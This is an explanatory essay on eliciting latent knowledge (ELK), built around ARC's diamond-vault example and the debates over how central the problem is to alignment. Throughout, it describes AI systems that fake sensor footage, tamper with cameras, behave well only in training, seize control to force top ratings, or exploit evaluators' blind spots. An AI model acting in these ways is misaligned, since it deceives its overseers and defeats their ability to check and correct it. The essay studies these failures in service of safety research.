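# Why solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is argued to be central to AI alignment

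## What eliciting latent knowledge is, and what is claimed for solving it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot check. The name comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that works on AI alignment, the task of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) presented ELK as an open problem that they thought was central to aligning powerful machine learning systems, though ARC did not claim that solving it would solve alignment. Other researchers took up the view that ELK is central. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the research group EleutherAI, describes it as a problem that "seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment".

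### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's running example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault against thieves. The system's defences are too intricate for people to follow, so they judge each plan by the camera footage the system predicts for it and approve plans whose footage shows the diamond still on its pedestal. Some approved plans keep the diamond safe, but others produce equally good footage by swapping it for a convincing fake or feeding the camera a false picture.

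The system has two main parts. The predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage those actions would produce. The planner searches over many sequences and picks one whose forecast is rated highly by people, or by a model trained to imitate their ratings. A planner that searches hard enough for good footage can find a plan that fakes it, even if nobody designed the system to deceive. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account of the problem, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The system may be able to stop him, but the human rater sees a diamond and approves, so training pushes the system towards letting him do it.

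The predictor "knows" about the fake in a fairly plain sense. To forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the real one has left the building, the model has to represent whatever produces the picture. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no formal definition of knowledge. One informal sign they give is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact and thereby improves the model's performance at its task. They also limit themselves to "narrow elicitation", which covers questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer, such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" but not "Would this be a good future?"

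### Two reporters with the same score

To answer questions about what the predictor knows, ARC uses a trained component called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers in ordinary language. It might be a second output "head" on the same network, so that it shares the predictor's computation. The obvious way to train it is on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, so any tampering is blatant and people can tell from the footage what happened. Developers would reward the reporter for correct answers in these cases and hope that it also answers honestly in cases that people cannot judge.

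Two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and answers based on what it finds. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person watching would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

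The trainers chose only cases in which the person watching concludes correctly. In these cases, the two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator, give identical answers and receive an identical loss, the error score that training drives down, so the data cannot favour one over the other. They give different answers only when the footage would fool a person, which is when nobody can supply a correct label and the answer matters most. Mistakes in the labels make things worse, since the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator receives a higher loss for answering correctly.

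Better labels rule out only some of the reporters that imitate humans. Christiano and colleagues consider having a skilled human run the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then label the result herself. She knows which software flaw she exploited, but an observer might never think of it, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets some answers wrong. A reporter that imitates a more thorough human, one who checks for every flaw a person could think of, still answers every training question correctly. It fails only when an attack relies on something no human understands, and human operators will not produce examples of such attacks.

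Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal version of this worry. They define an honest answer as the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the system observes, so an honest answer can be false if that model is mistaken. They represent training with a causal diagram in which the reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe. If the evaluator never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it, any training method that does not distinguish between systems performing optimally in training may produce an "evaluation simulator", their more general version of ARC's human simulator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that stays optimal under all changes of circumstance is the simulator.

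The main theorem is narrower than the paper's title because it shows only that dishonesty is possible, not how likely it is. It still allows for methods that are not indifferent, such as those that inspect a model's internals and favour the direct translator on those grounds. ARC was already looking for such methods. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the human and the machine describe the world with the same variables. This sets aside the difficulty discussed in much of ARC's report, that of matching human concepts such as "diamond" to a model that may represent the world quite differently.

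### What "worst case" and "alignment" mean here

ARC's claim concerns a worst-case solution to ELK, meaning a training method that yields honest answers however the system's internal reasoning turns out. ARC's researchers look for one through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible AI on which it would fail. One plausible failure means the builder must try again, even if real networks would probably turn out otherwise. ARC sets this strict standard because it fears that a method that depends on people outsmarting the system could stop working soon after systems surpass people, with little warning and little time to find another.

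ARC also requires a solution to use only a little more computation than the unaligned benchmark, the most capable system that ordinary training would yield. If safety took far more computation than that, developers would have an incentive to do without it.

Researchers commonly divide alignment into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means finding a training objective that we would be happy to see a system maximise. "Footage in which the diamond looks safe" is not such an objective. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than oneself when the overseer cannot obtain ground truth, which links it directly to ELK. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system pursues the chosen objective rather than another that merely fitted the training data. The most alarming failure of inner alignment is deceptive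 alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals once it is safe to do so.

### How strong the claim is

ARC writes that a worst-case solution to ELK "may be sufficient" for outer alignment, but this depends on three other unfinished ideas. Amplification helps a person judge better by letting her delegate parts of a question to AI assistants. Imitative generalization searches for the knowledge or instructions that would let assisted humans predict or act as well as a trained model. Indirect normativity defines a goal by what people would conclude after a process of reflection that they trust. Christiano and his co-authors believe that these ideas could combine with ELK to produce a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. They call the ideas "still rough" and expect their picture to change.

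They claim less about inner alignment. They say a solution "would probably help", but that the whole plan "wouldn't eliminate x-risk from misaligned power-seeking even if implemented perfectly" (x-risk is existential risk), because its last step might still train a deceptively aligned system.

The same report describes ELK as "much narrower than 'alignment'" and lists problems it does not address, including the complexity of human values and the incentives of powerful optimisers. ARC's later overview of its work, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, treats ELK as one of two central subproblems. The other is alignment robustness, which means keeping a system aligned on inputs unlike those used in training.

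Some of ARC's phrasing can be read as making the stronger claim. The 2021 report calls ELK a good candidate for the subproblem that hides all the "real meat" of alignment. Christiano goes further in a talk abstract, which appears in Gerlach's event notice, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. He writes that a method for getting such knowledge out of a model "would go much of the way towards safely deploying powerful AI", even if it worked only in the most straightforward cases. That is a large claim, but it falls well short of claiming that such a method would be enough for safe deployment.

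The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once considered mechanistic anomaly detection, which means trying to notice when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, the most promising route to ELK. In ARC's later *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member giving his own view lists it as an optional ingredient, "mostly on the back burner". The change shows that the route proved hard, but it has no bearing on how much a solution would be worth.

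### The argument, premise by premise

ARC makes its case in several places and never numbers the steps. Put in order, they run as follows.

1. Powerful systems will be selected for consequences that look good to people. A planner that searches for highly rated forecasts is one example, and a system trained directly on human approval is another. ARC's fear is that this will work very well, so that somebody will build such systems whatever the risk. The premise would be false if developers could get equal capability while approving only steps that people understand, with no scoring of outcomes.

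2. Those systems will know facts that would change people's judgements. If overseers knew everything the model knew, according to a reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC's hoped-for training would be ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback and there would be nothing to elicit. Small experiments give the premise some support. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and found that simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations could usually recover the correct answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) draws a similar moral from other studies, that relevant knowledge is often present before a model reliably expresses it. But the experimenters with "Bob" had the right answers to hand, and the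 premise is about facts that overseers lack. It would fail if systems reached good-looking outcomes without representing what had gone wrong.

3. Honest answers would let people reject bad actions. An owner who asks whether the diamond is still on its pedestal and gets the answer "no" can refuse the plan without understanding how the trick works. Against this would count any serious harm that no question people can frame would bring to light.

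4. Judgements of this kind can be built up into a goal that is safe to maximise. This is a much bigger step than vetoing a plan. A person can judge whether the next day leaves her safe and able to think, but she cannot judge the next thousand years, so ARC would have her pass the larger questions on to future selves whom she trusts. A slow corruption of those selves that looked acceptable at every stage would break the chain.

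5. The same techniques would help against deceptive alignment. Both problems call for some way to make training prefer an honest policy over a different policy with an equal score. The premise falls if whatever singles out the direct translator turns out to depend on something peculiar to reporters, or if a deceptive system can corrupt the reporter too.

6. People cannot avoid the problem cheaply. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable planner may get round them, and ARC's authors dislike the prospect of people adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from their own guard. They also set out two hopes that would defeat the premise. Honesty on easy questions may simply carry over to hard ones, even in very capable systems. Or people may get by with weaker AI, whose work they can check piece by piece, until those systems have helped to solve alignment. ARC's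 own phrase is that we must "deal with or avoid" the risk, which concedes that avoidance is conceivable.

7. Much of the difficulty of alignment lies here. What ARC says most directly is more limited, that ELK contains much of the difficulty of its own plan for outer alignment, and the basis for this is that its researchers looked at the more obvious hard cases in the other steps. It is a judgement by the people who drew up the plan. A solution to ELK that left the rest of alignment about as hard as before would refute it. There is also an awkward way for the premise to be true: if solving ELK required solving everything else first, the difficulty would indeed lie here, and naming it would have gained us very little.

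The first three premises are enough to make a solution worth having, since an owner who can ask about the diamond is better off than one who can only watch the footage. If the fourth premise were false, people could still veto particular plans, but ARC's claim about outer alignment would fail. If the sixth were false, ELK could be worth solving without being necessary.

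## How honest answers would change which actions are approved

The vault system scores plans before it carries any of them out, so an honest answer given after the scoring but before the action can still change what happens.

Without a reporter, the system carries out the plan whose predicted footage gets the highest score from the rating model, which imitates human judgements. The score depends only on the footage, so two plans with the same predicted footage get the same score even if different things happen in the room.

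With a solution to ELK, the reporter answers questions about each plan after the forecast, and the person uses both the footage and the answers to rate the plan. Suppose the footage shows a diamond on its pedestal, but the reporter answers "no" to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Someone who would have approved the plan now rejects it, and the rating model learns from the revised judgement. The planner can search as hard as before, but plans that fake the footage no longer get a higher rating for it.

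### Why one "no" is enough

The owner only has to decide whether to run the plan, not repair it or work out how the trick was meant to work. The plan might consist of ten thousand commands to locks, lights and motors that no engineer could follow, but she does not want it if it ends with the diamond gone. If the "no" is a mistake, she loses one plan and can look for another.

A "yes" is less conclusive than a "no". *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan that tampers undetectably with every sensor and feeds in the data they would have recorded if the system had done nothing. The plan can then continue in any way that doesn't undo the tampering. *Is ELK enough?* points out that an honest reporter would answer the question about the diamond with "no" if somebody later steals it and "yes" otherwise. So in some versions of the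 plan, the owner would get a true "yes" about her diamond even though she could no longer see what was happening in her vault.

In this case, the owner also needs to ask whether the video shows what is actually happening in the room. An honest reporter would answer "no", and ARC relies on this question to rule out tampering. She can therefore reject a plan because of one bad answer, but she should approve it only if every answer on her list is good.

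All these questions are about the vault. "Are you trying to deceive me?" may seem more direct, but it would be less useful. In the simplest version of the system, the planner is a brute-force search that tries sequences of actions and keeps the one with the best score. Such a search has no intention of deceiving anyone, so the honest answer is "no", and the diamond may be gone all the same. People would also have to agree on what it means for a network to try or to lie, whereas they already know what it means for a diamond to leave a room. (A system that deliberately behaves well until its developers deploy it raises further problems.)

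It is also much easier to tell when a reporter has failed if the questions are about plain events rather than the system's motives. ARC counts a wrong answer as a failure of the training method only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously false, and the model knows that it is false. Suppose the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because a convincing fake will be on the pedestal. If it can also predict how people use words such as "diamond" and "in the room", a reporter that answers "yes, the diamond is in the room" has clearly failed.

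### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the planner has narrowed its search to two plans. The first locks the inner doors when a thief approaches. Its forecast shows the diamond safe in most cases but leaves some chance that the thief gets through, so the rating model gives it 0.90. The second lets the thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a flawless image of the diamond still in place. That image stays the same whatever the thief does, so the forecast appears to show the diamond safe in almost every case, and the rating model gives it 0.99.

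Now suppose the total score is the footage rating if the reporter answers "yes" to "Is the diamond still there?" and zero if it answers "no".

| Reporter | Answer for the honest plan | Answer for the fake | Score of the honest plan | Score of the fake | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.90 | 0.99 | Fake |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.99 | Fake |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | 0.90 | 0 | Honest plan |

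The human simulator doesn't change which action the owner approves. If anything, it leaves her worse off than having no reporter, because its answers look like independent confirmation that her diamond is safe. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which discusses entries to a contest for ELK proposals, illustrates why with two worlds. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. Because the footage is identical, a human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, whereas a direct translator can distinguish them.

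How much weight raters give the answer also matters. If they treated a "no" as a minor flaw and deducted 0.05, the fake would still score higher, at 0.94 to 0.90. The deduction has to exceed 0.09 for the honest plan to score higher. Multiplying the score by zero avoids this problem, since no footage is good enough to make up for a missing diamond.

### What happens when the planner searches harder

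With only two plans, the owner might hope to spot the fake herself. But a capable planner would consider far more, and the more plans it searches, the more likely it is to come across a fake.

Suppose again that 1 plan in 10,000 is a perfect fake, that all the others keep the diamond safe, and that the planner draws plans independently at random. The probability that a search over n plans contains at least one fake is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 plans and 63% for 10,000. If perfect fakes always get better footage ratings than honest plans, a system with no reporter will carry out a fake whenever its search finds one. The larger search is riskier because it covers more plans, not because its planner is more deceptive.

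A reporter that misses 1% of fakes and never raises a false alarm would let the owner search a hundred times as many plans for the same risk. In a search over a million plans, about 100 will be fakes, and on average the reporter will miss one. A missed fake keeps its high score and wins. The chance that at least one fake gets past the reporter is about 63%, the same as in the search over 10,000 plans with no reporter.

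The reporter gives the wrong answer for about one plan in a million, which makes it 99.9999% accurate. But accuracy averaged over random plans is a poor guide here, since a reporter that always answered "yes" would already be right 99.99% of the time. The system carries out the plan with the highest score rather than a random one, and the reporter's rare mistakes are concentrated among the highest-scoring plans.

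ARC wants a reporter that is guaranteed to expose every plan that only looks successful, not just most of them. If the reporter misses such plans at any fixed rate above zero, a planner that searches enough plans will eventually find one that gets through.

The calculation is crude, and the real risk could be higher or lower. A planner that learned which plans score well would find the reporter's blind spots much faster than random draws would. But an owner who never searched more than 100 plans would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting an undetected fake, and she might reasonably accept that, so the case for a guarantee depends on people wanting very powerful search.

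### Would more sensors do?

To protect a diamond, most people would add more cameras before trying to interpret a neural network. ARC considers this option, including cameras that watch one another, so that a thief or the vault's own AI would have to tamper with all of them at once. Astral Codex Ten also suggests giving the raters a 3D model of the whole room and hiring a good security expert to make the camera unhackable.

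Astral Codex Ten calls these "trivial kludges" and asks readers to assume a world in which they can never be fully sure that their information channels are intact. This is a reasonable way to isolate the theoretical problem, but it assumes that better sensors fail, so it is not evidence that they would.

Christiano and colleagues think that independent sensors are a good precaution, but that their success would be "at best an empirical contingency", meaning that the sensors might happen to be good enough for one system and not for the next. In the worked example, suppose extra cameras make perfect fakes a hundred times rarer, so that only 1 plan in a million fools all of them. This helps exactly as much as a reporter that misses 1% of fakes. A search over 10,000 plans now has about a 1% chance of containing a fake, but a search over a million again has a 63% chance.

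That may be all the owner needs. A bank, for example, does not need an unbreakable vault as long as breaking in costs more than it is worth. But the owner also wants a better guard. Each improvement that helps the AI find clever ways to stop thieves may also help it fool the cameras, so the cameras have to keep improving too.

A direct translator would not have to keep up in this way, because a predictor that can forecast the pictures from fifty fooled cameras also represents whatever is fooling them. There is still good reason to install the cameras, and they may be enough with a weak planner, but they don't provide the guarantee ARC wants.

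### Is trusting the reporter any different from trusting the AI?

Some critics think that the reporter doesn't solve the problem of trust, because if the owner cannot trust the AI not to deceive her, she has little reason to trust an answer that comes from the same AI. They also suspect that a clever enough AI would find a way around any arrangement people design.

Astral Codex Ten describes how a strawberry-picking robot with the wrong goal could give honest answers that reveal this, even though it seems to have no reason to. The answers can come from a separate output head, trained for a different purpose. For example, a chess program that plays against itself might have one head trained to make White win and another trained to make Black win, with both drawing on the same understanding of the position. Similarly, developers could train one head to pick strawberries and another to report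 truthfully what the network knows.

This shows that two outputs can share knowledge without sharing a goal, but training might still not give the truth-telling head the goal that developers want. It could produce a human simulator instead. The critics are therefore right that nobody should trust a reporter merely because it is a separate component. ARC agrees, which is why it treats ELK as an open problem. Its argument at this stage is only about how valuable an honest reporter would be if somebody knew how to train one.

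Even so, the owner needs a much narrower kind of trust in the reporter than she would need in a planner, and that trust may be easier to justify. A planner she trusted completely would have to choose well among all possible actions, including ones she cannot understand, while the reporter only has to answer correctly whether a diamond is in a room. Only a false "yes" puts the diamond at risk, since a false "no" just leads her to reject a plan that would have worked.

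In the vault, the planner can affect the world only through a plan that has passed the scoring step. Even a very clever plan to steal the diamond does no harm if an honest reporter exposes it beforehand. A critic who argues that a clever enough AI could get around anything would need to explain how its plan gets past the reporter, and the AI's general intelligence doesn't explain that.

### Does optimising against an evaluator always end badly?

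In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner argues that every attempt to align an agent to a robust grading scheme is doomed. If an agent cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce, it cares about her verdict rather than about diamonds. It therefore has a reason to look for plans that she overrates.

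One human guard might want a diamond to be safe, while another wants its owner to believe it is safe. The two behave alike while the owner is smarter than both of them. Once they become smarter than she is, the second guard has a strong reason to study her blind spots, and the first still has none. Making the owner smarter delays the problem but doesn't change the second guard's motive.

A version of this problem arises even if the planner has no motives. Anyone who picks the highest of many imperfect estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, an effect called the optimiser's curse. The search over a million plans is an extreme case, in which a single undetected fake scores higher than every honest plan. A planner that searches for plans to which the reporter answers "yes" is likewise selecting for the reporter's mistakes.

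How serious the pressure is depends on how people use the reporter. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, considers AI "helpers" that assist in overseeing a main system. The main system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or has "situational awareness", an understanding of its own circumstances. Exploitation is less likely when the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output, as in the essay's example of a helper that inspects a network for signs that it has developed a search process with a goal of its own.

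This suggests keeping the reporter out of the search and using it only to check the winner. About 100 of the same million plans are fakes, and the reporter still misses 1% of the fakes it checks. A search that ranks plans on footage alone will almost certainly pick a fake. If the owner shuts the system down when the reporter rejects that plan, her risk is about 1%. But if she keeps asking for the next-best plan until one passes, she will work her way through the fakes, and her risk climbs back to about 63% because the final check has become part of the search. Shutting down is much safer, but it leaves her without a plan for guarding the diamond.

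Turner would avoid the contest between planner and evaluator. He thinks it is easy to give plausible accounts of training that do not require a robust objective. Rewards during training could shape an agent that values diamonds themselves, and such an agent would have no reason to search for plans that merely look good to an evaluator.

Critics replied that the same mistake can happen earlier. If overseers reward an agent for producing a picture of a diamond that they mistake for a real one, the agent may come to value pictures and pursue them just as hard as another agent would pursue a flawed evaluator's approval. Turner answers that values can be somewhat off without disaster. A person whose taste for sweets differs a little from her neighbour's still likes sweets, whereas an evaluator that has to grade every possible plan can fail because of a single bad mistake. The critics answered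 that an evaluator does not need to be perfect either, only good enough that the particular agent it faces cannot find its errors.

Both sides argue mainly from thought experiments, which do not settle what kind of error would be worse in practice. Turner has a strong case against treating a merely good reporter as a target for unlimited search, and the arithmetic of the million plans supports it. His case against ELK itself is weaker. The overseers rewarded a picture because they could not tell whether the diamond was real, and an honest reporter would have told them. Someone who followed Turner's approach might therefore also want a solution to ELK, in order to reward the right behaviour during training. That would use the reporter as a source of training signal, which is one of the uses that FAR AI's essay describes as risky.

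ARC wants to keep the full power of the search, so it cannot answer Turner by using the reporter less aggressively. Its reply has to rest on the guarantee. The planner could exploit the reporter only with a plan for which the predictor represents the theft but the reporter still answers "yes", and a worst-case solution would leave no such plans. Turner's objection then becomes a doubt about whether anyone can achieve that guarantee, and a warning that a hard enough search will find plans whose danger the predictor itself does not represent.

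## The place of ELK in a plan for outer alignment

ARC also wants to use honest answers as one step in a plan to produce a reward that a very capable AI could safely maximise, which is a more ambitious use than guarding a vault. The plan starts with an AI that nobody has tried to make safe.

### The system a safe method has to match

Developers build this AI, the unaligned benchmark, by choosing an architecture, a loss function and an optimisation algorithm, then training until the loss is low. The loss might measure how well a model predicts video or how well an agent performs a task in the world.

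Christiano and colleagues define success at ELK by comparison with this benchmark. Developers may change the model's architecture and training so that it can also answer questions in ordinary language, but the changes to training must require few extra resources. The new model must run about as fast as the benchmark and do about as well at the original task when nobody is asking it questions. When somebody asks one, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

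An older argument of Christiano's, which *Notes on Learning the Prior* summarises, suggests why safe systems would have to keep up with unsafe ones. Information that people cannot check is likely to be very useful, so agents that exploit it to gain influence could outcompete agents that developers have limited to what people can check. If so, a laboratory couldn't spend unlimited time and money trying to understand a finished model.

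### Baking cakes in four steps

ARC illustrates its plan with a deliberately silly example in which the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake delicious cakes. The benchmark AI, "Cakey", gets a score from 1 to 10 for each cake it bakes. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. ARC wants to obtain the skills and knowledge that Cakey gains in training without training an AI to maximise cake scores.

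1. Search for instructions. Developers start with the baking task and a large space of possible instructions, and look for instructions that would let people with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's. The search could fail because no usable instructions are good enough, or because finding them costs far more than training Cakey. It could also succeed in an unhelpful way. The best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation", and people could follow them to a superb cake without understanding the simulation at all.

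2. Solve ELK for whatever the search finds. Developers start with the opaque simulation and need a way to translate its contents into things people care about, such as whether "people" in a predicted future are "alive". If they get a human simulator instead, they learn only what someone watching that future would believe.

3. Score predicted futures. The assisted people use the simulation and the translation to rate possible futures, favouring those in which humans stay safe, keep their options open and can leave larger questions to their future selves. ARC thinks they would need only mundane facts for this. They could still overlook a harm, or trust future selves who turn out to judge badly.

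4. Turn the scores into a reward. Developers train a reward model on the scores and use it to train a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey". The reward model may misjudge futures unlike those it learned from, and a strong optimiser will tend to find them. Even if the reward is right, the new AI might behave well only during training.

A mistake in the translation affects the rest of the plan. If the translation describes a future full of convincing automata as one full of healthy people, the raters give that future a high score, the reward model learns to do the same, and the new AI has a reason to bring that future about.

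In the vault example, the predictor and planner were separate from the start, so people could question the predictor directly and didn't need to search for instructions. Cakey is a single trained system whose knowledge may be hard to separate from a drive for high scores. The search for instructions is meant to recover what such an agent knows without producing the agent.

### Why better-informed people might still fall behind

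An alternative that may seem simpler is to leave out the translation and help people understand more. Several proposals aim to do this, including amplification and debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Both break hard questions into pieces small enough for people to check.

Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such methods work, and that the assistants honestly report whatever they find. A person with this help could operate the vault herself, stage attacks that no unaided person would think of, and label the results correctly. A reporter that imitated an unaided person would get some of those cases wrong, and training would penalize it for those errors.

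ARC's counterexample concerns how much computation learning takes. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in the direction that reduces its error. An adjustment can help even if nobody understands it. People learn through arguments, observations and experiments that make sense to them, and honest assistants would speed this up without changing how it works. There is no particular reason to expect both ways of learning to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation.

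ARC gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Training a more powerful AlphaFold might be much cheaper than training a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In that case, the best way to make predictions in biology might be to train large networks, and people might know nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

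In the vault, the AI might exploit transistor physics that no human understands to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous. If assisted people cannot work out this physics within the budget, no training example will include the attack. A reporter that reasons like the best-informed person the budget allows would then answer every training question correctly but miss the theft.

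Even if debaters knew as much as the predictor, that would not be enough, because a debater can win only by turning what it knows into an argument the judge can assess. A network may predict a protein's shape correctly without having any such argument. There is also some experimental evidence that the judge's capability matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, only when the weaker judge was above a certain level of capability. The test problems came from code, logic and mathematics, so this is at most indirect evidence about knowledge that nobody can explain.

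*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects that the only counterexample ARC gives to debate and amplification is their cost. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person helped by earlier models.) The post uses an imaginary conversation at a yacht party to suggest that cost hardly matters in the vault story, because an owner with a diamond to protect could pay more for a guard she can trust. The post's guess is that ARC cares about cost because of competition in the real world, and that the story doesn't reflect this.

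That seems right, but the objection still matters because ARC argues only that explanation could plausibly cost "much more" than prediction, and gives no estimate. If the benchmark cost $1 billion to train and a fully explained version cost $1.2 billion, a government could reasonably require every developer to pay the difference, but hardly anyone could pay for a version that cost $1 trillion. ARC's case against relying on debate and amplification holds only if the cost is closer to $1 trillion, or if even a small extra cost would put careful developers out of business. On the other hand, ARC reached this counterexample by assuming away every other problem with these methods, so even an affordable version might fail for reasons the report leaves aside.

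### Searching for knowledge instead of discovering it

If gradient descent is good at finding knowledge, people could try to use its results directly. Christiano proposes doing this through imitative generalization, which ARC would use for the first step of the cake plan. Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains it with an example about dogs.

Some people want to sort photographs of dogs by breed, but they don't know the breeds. In their labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow, while in their unlabelled ones, some huskies are on grass. A network trained on the labelled photographs might learn to identify huskies by the large number of white pixels in the bottom half of the picture. This rule would work on the labelled photographs but fail on the huskies on grass.

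Imitative generalization would instead search for a set of written instructions, z, that people could use to label the photographs. It looks for the instructions with the highest total score:

z* = argmax over z of [ log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) ]

Here xᵢ is a photograph and yᵢ its label. P(z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions z before seeing the labelled photographs, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability she would give the correct label if she followed them. Nobody could judge every candidate by hand, so developers train models to imitate her judgements.

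"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white pixels at the bottom" fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for both and the choice depends on P(z). A person finds the description of a dog far more plausible, so it has a higher P(z) and is chosen. People then use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to label the rest as they would. Because people have already labelled some of the new photographs, the network doesn't have to guess how a rule learned on snow applies to grass.

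In the cake plan, z would contain whatever knowledge people need to match Cakey. This addresses the problem of how much work it would take people to discover that knowledge through science. The search would find it for them, and they would only have to use it.

It is much less clear what z should look like. Written instructions that contained everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and Barnes doubts that text could convey something like protein folding with reasonable effort. She also considers making z a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then run the network without understanding every calculation, but only if the notes are true. A note that calls the snow detector a "husky detector" would fit the labelled photographs just as well as a correct one.

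Barnes hopes people would notice something odd if snow alone could set off the husky detector, without ears or a tail. This is a small version of ELK, because two descriptions of the same network agree on the training data but disagree about a husky on a lawn. She calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

*Notes on Learning the Prior* raises a different difficulty. P(z) is a judgement about the whole of z, and a person who can take in only a little of z at a time has no obvious way to make it. Labelling a single photograph, by contrast, may require only a small part of z, much as a reader can look up one dog in an encyclopedia. The post also considers whether z would have to contain something very close to the weights of the network trained in the ordinary way. If so, imitative generalization might turn into interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute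 internally.

In a comment on the post, Geoffrey Irving describes two ways the method could be safe if people can understand only a simplified version of what the model knows. The simplification might be close enough to the full model that the difference falls within the safety margin. Otherwise, "something like ELK" would have to work, so that developers could restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

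### A good model with no diamond in it

ARC again assumes that these technical problems have been solved, and still finds a counterexample. The search favors the model that predicts best, and that model may have a different ontology, meaning a different set of basic categories for describing the world, with no diamond in it at all. People hope that the search will instead add to their picture of the world, perhaps with better physics of transistors, and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were.

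The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people find a description in familiar terms a billion times more plausible than an alien one, but the alien one gives each observation a 5% higher probability. The two are tied after about 425 observations, and after 1,000 the alien one is ahead by a factor of more than a trillion. People's sense of what is plausible can decide between descriptions that predict equally well, as it did for the huskies, but with enough data, better predictions outweigh it.

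Christiano described the mismatch more formally in *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021). A person thinks of the world as being in one of many possible states s, and O(s) is what she would observe in each. A function called Answer takes a question and her beliefs about the state, and returns a reply. If the question is whether there is a cat in the room, the reply might be that there was until recently but it has probably just left. An idealised person who observes ω therefore answers the question q with

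HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Answer works only with beliefs about states in the person's own model. If an AI's beliefs are about other kinds of states, somebody has to translate them before they can go into the formula. Developers could avoid translating by using the beliefs a person would form from ω instead, but this produces the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that thinks in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. They find such a clean mismatch useful to think about but not very likely. They also imagine an AI that forecasts society using alien principles about memes, without referring to what individual people believe. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which parts of the AI's thinking don't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept.

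ARC sees a possible way forward. It compares the situation to aliens giving us a program that simulates our universe, along with a computer to run it on. Working out the simulation's rules from scratch might take civilisation tens of thousands of years, but we could watch the program run and look for the parts that correspond to tables and people. The right correspondence might "click into place" within a few years. Rather than rely on this hope, ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might be given, so that developers could train a reporter to find it without waiting for people to do the work.

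ARC calls this part of ELK ontology identification. The researchers wrote that it might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Is translation really the hard step?

Christiano spent much of 2021 trying to get past this step before ARC came to focus on it. In May, he wrote in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that he didn't know whether the problem was "a relatively unimportant special case of alignment, or one of the core difficulties". His *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, from June, contrasts an honest answerer with a predictor of human answers.

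The May post uses a calculation to illustrate why training might not produce an honest model. Suppose it takes a trillion bits to specify a model of the world. The model already contains people, so predicting their answers takes only another 1,000 bits. Translating the model's knowledge into natural language takes another 10,000, because the translator has to encode what words mean. If training favours simpler models, the predictor of human answers has an advantage of 9,000 bits.

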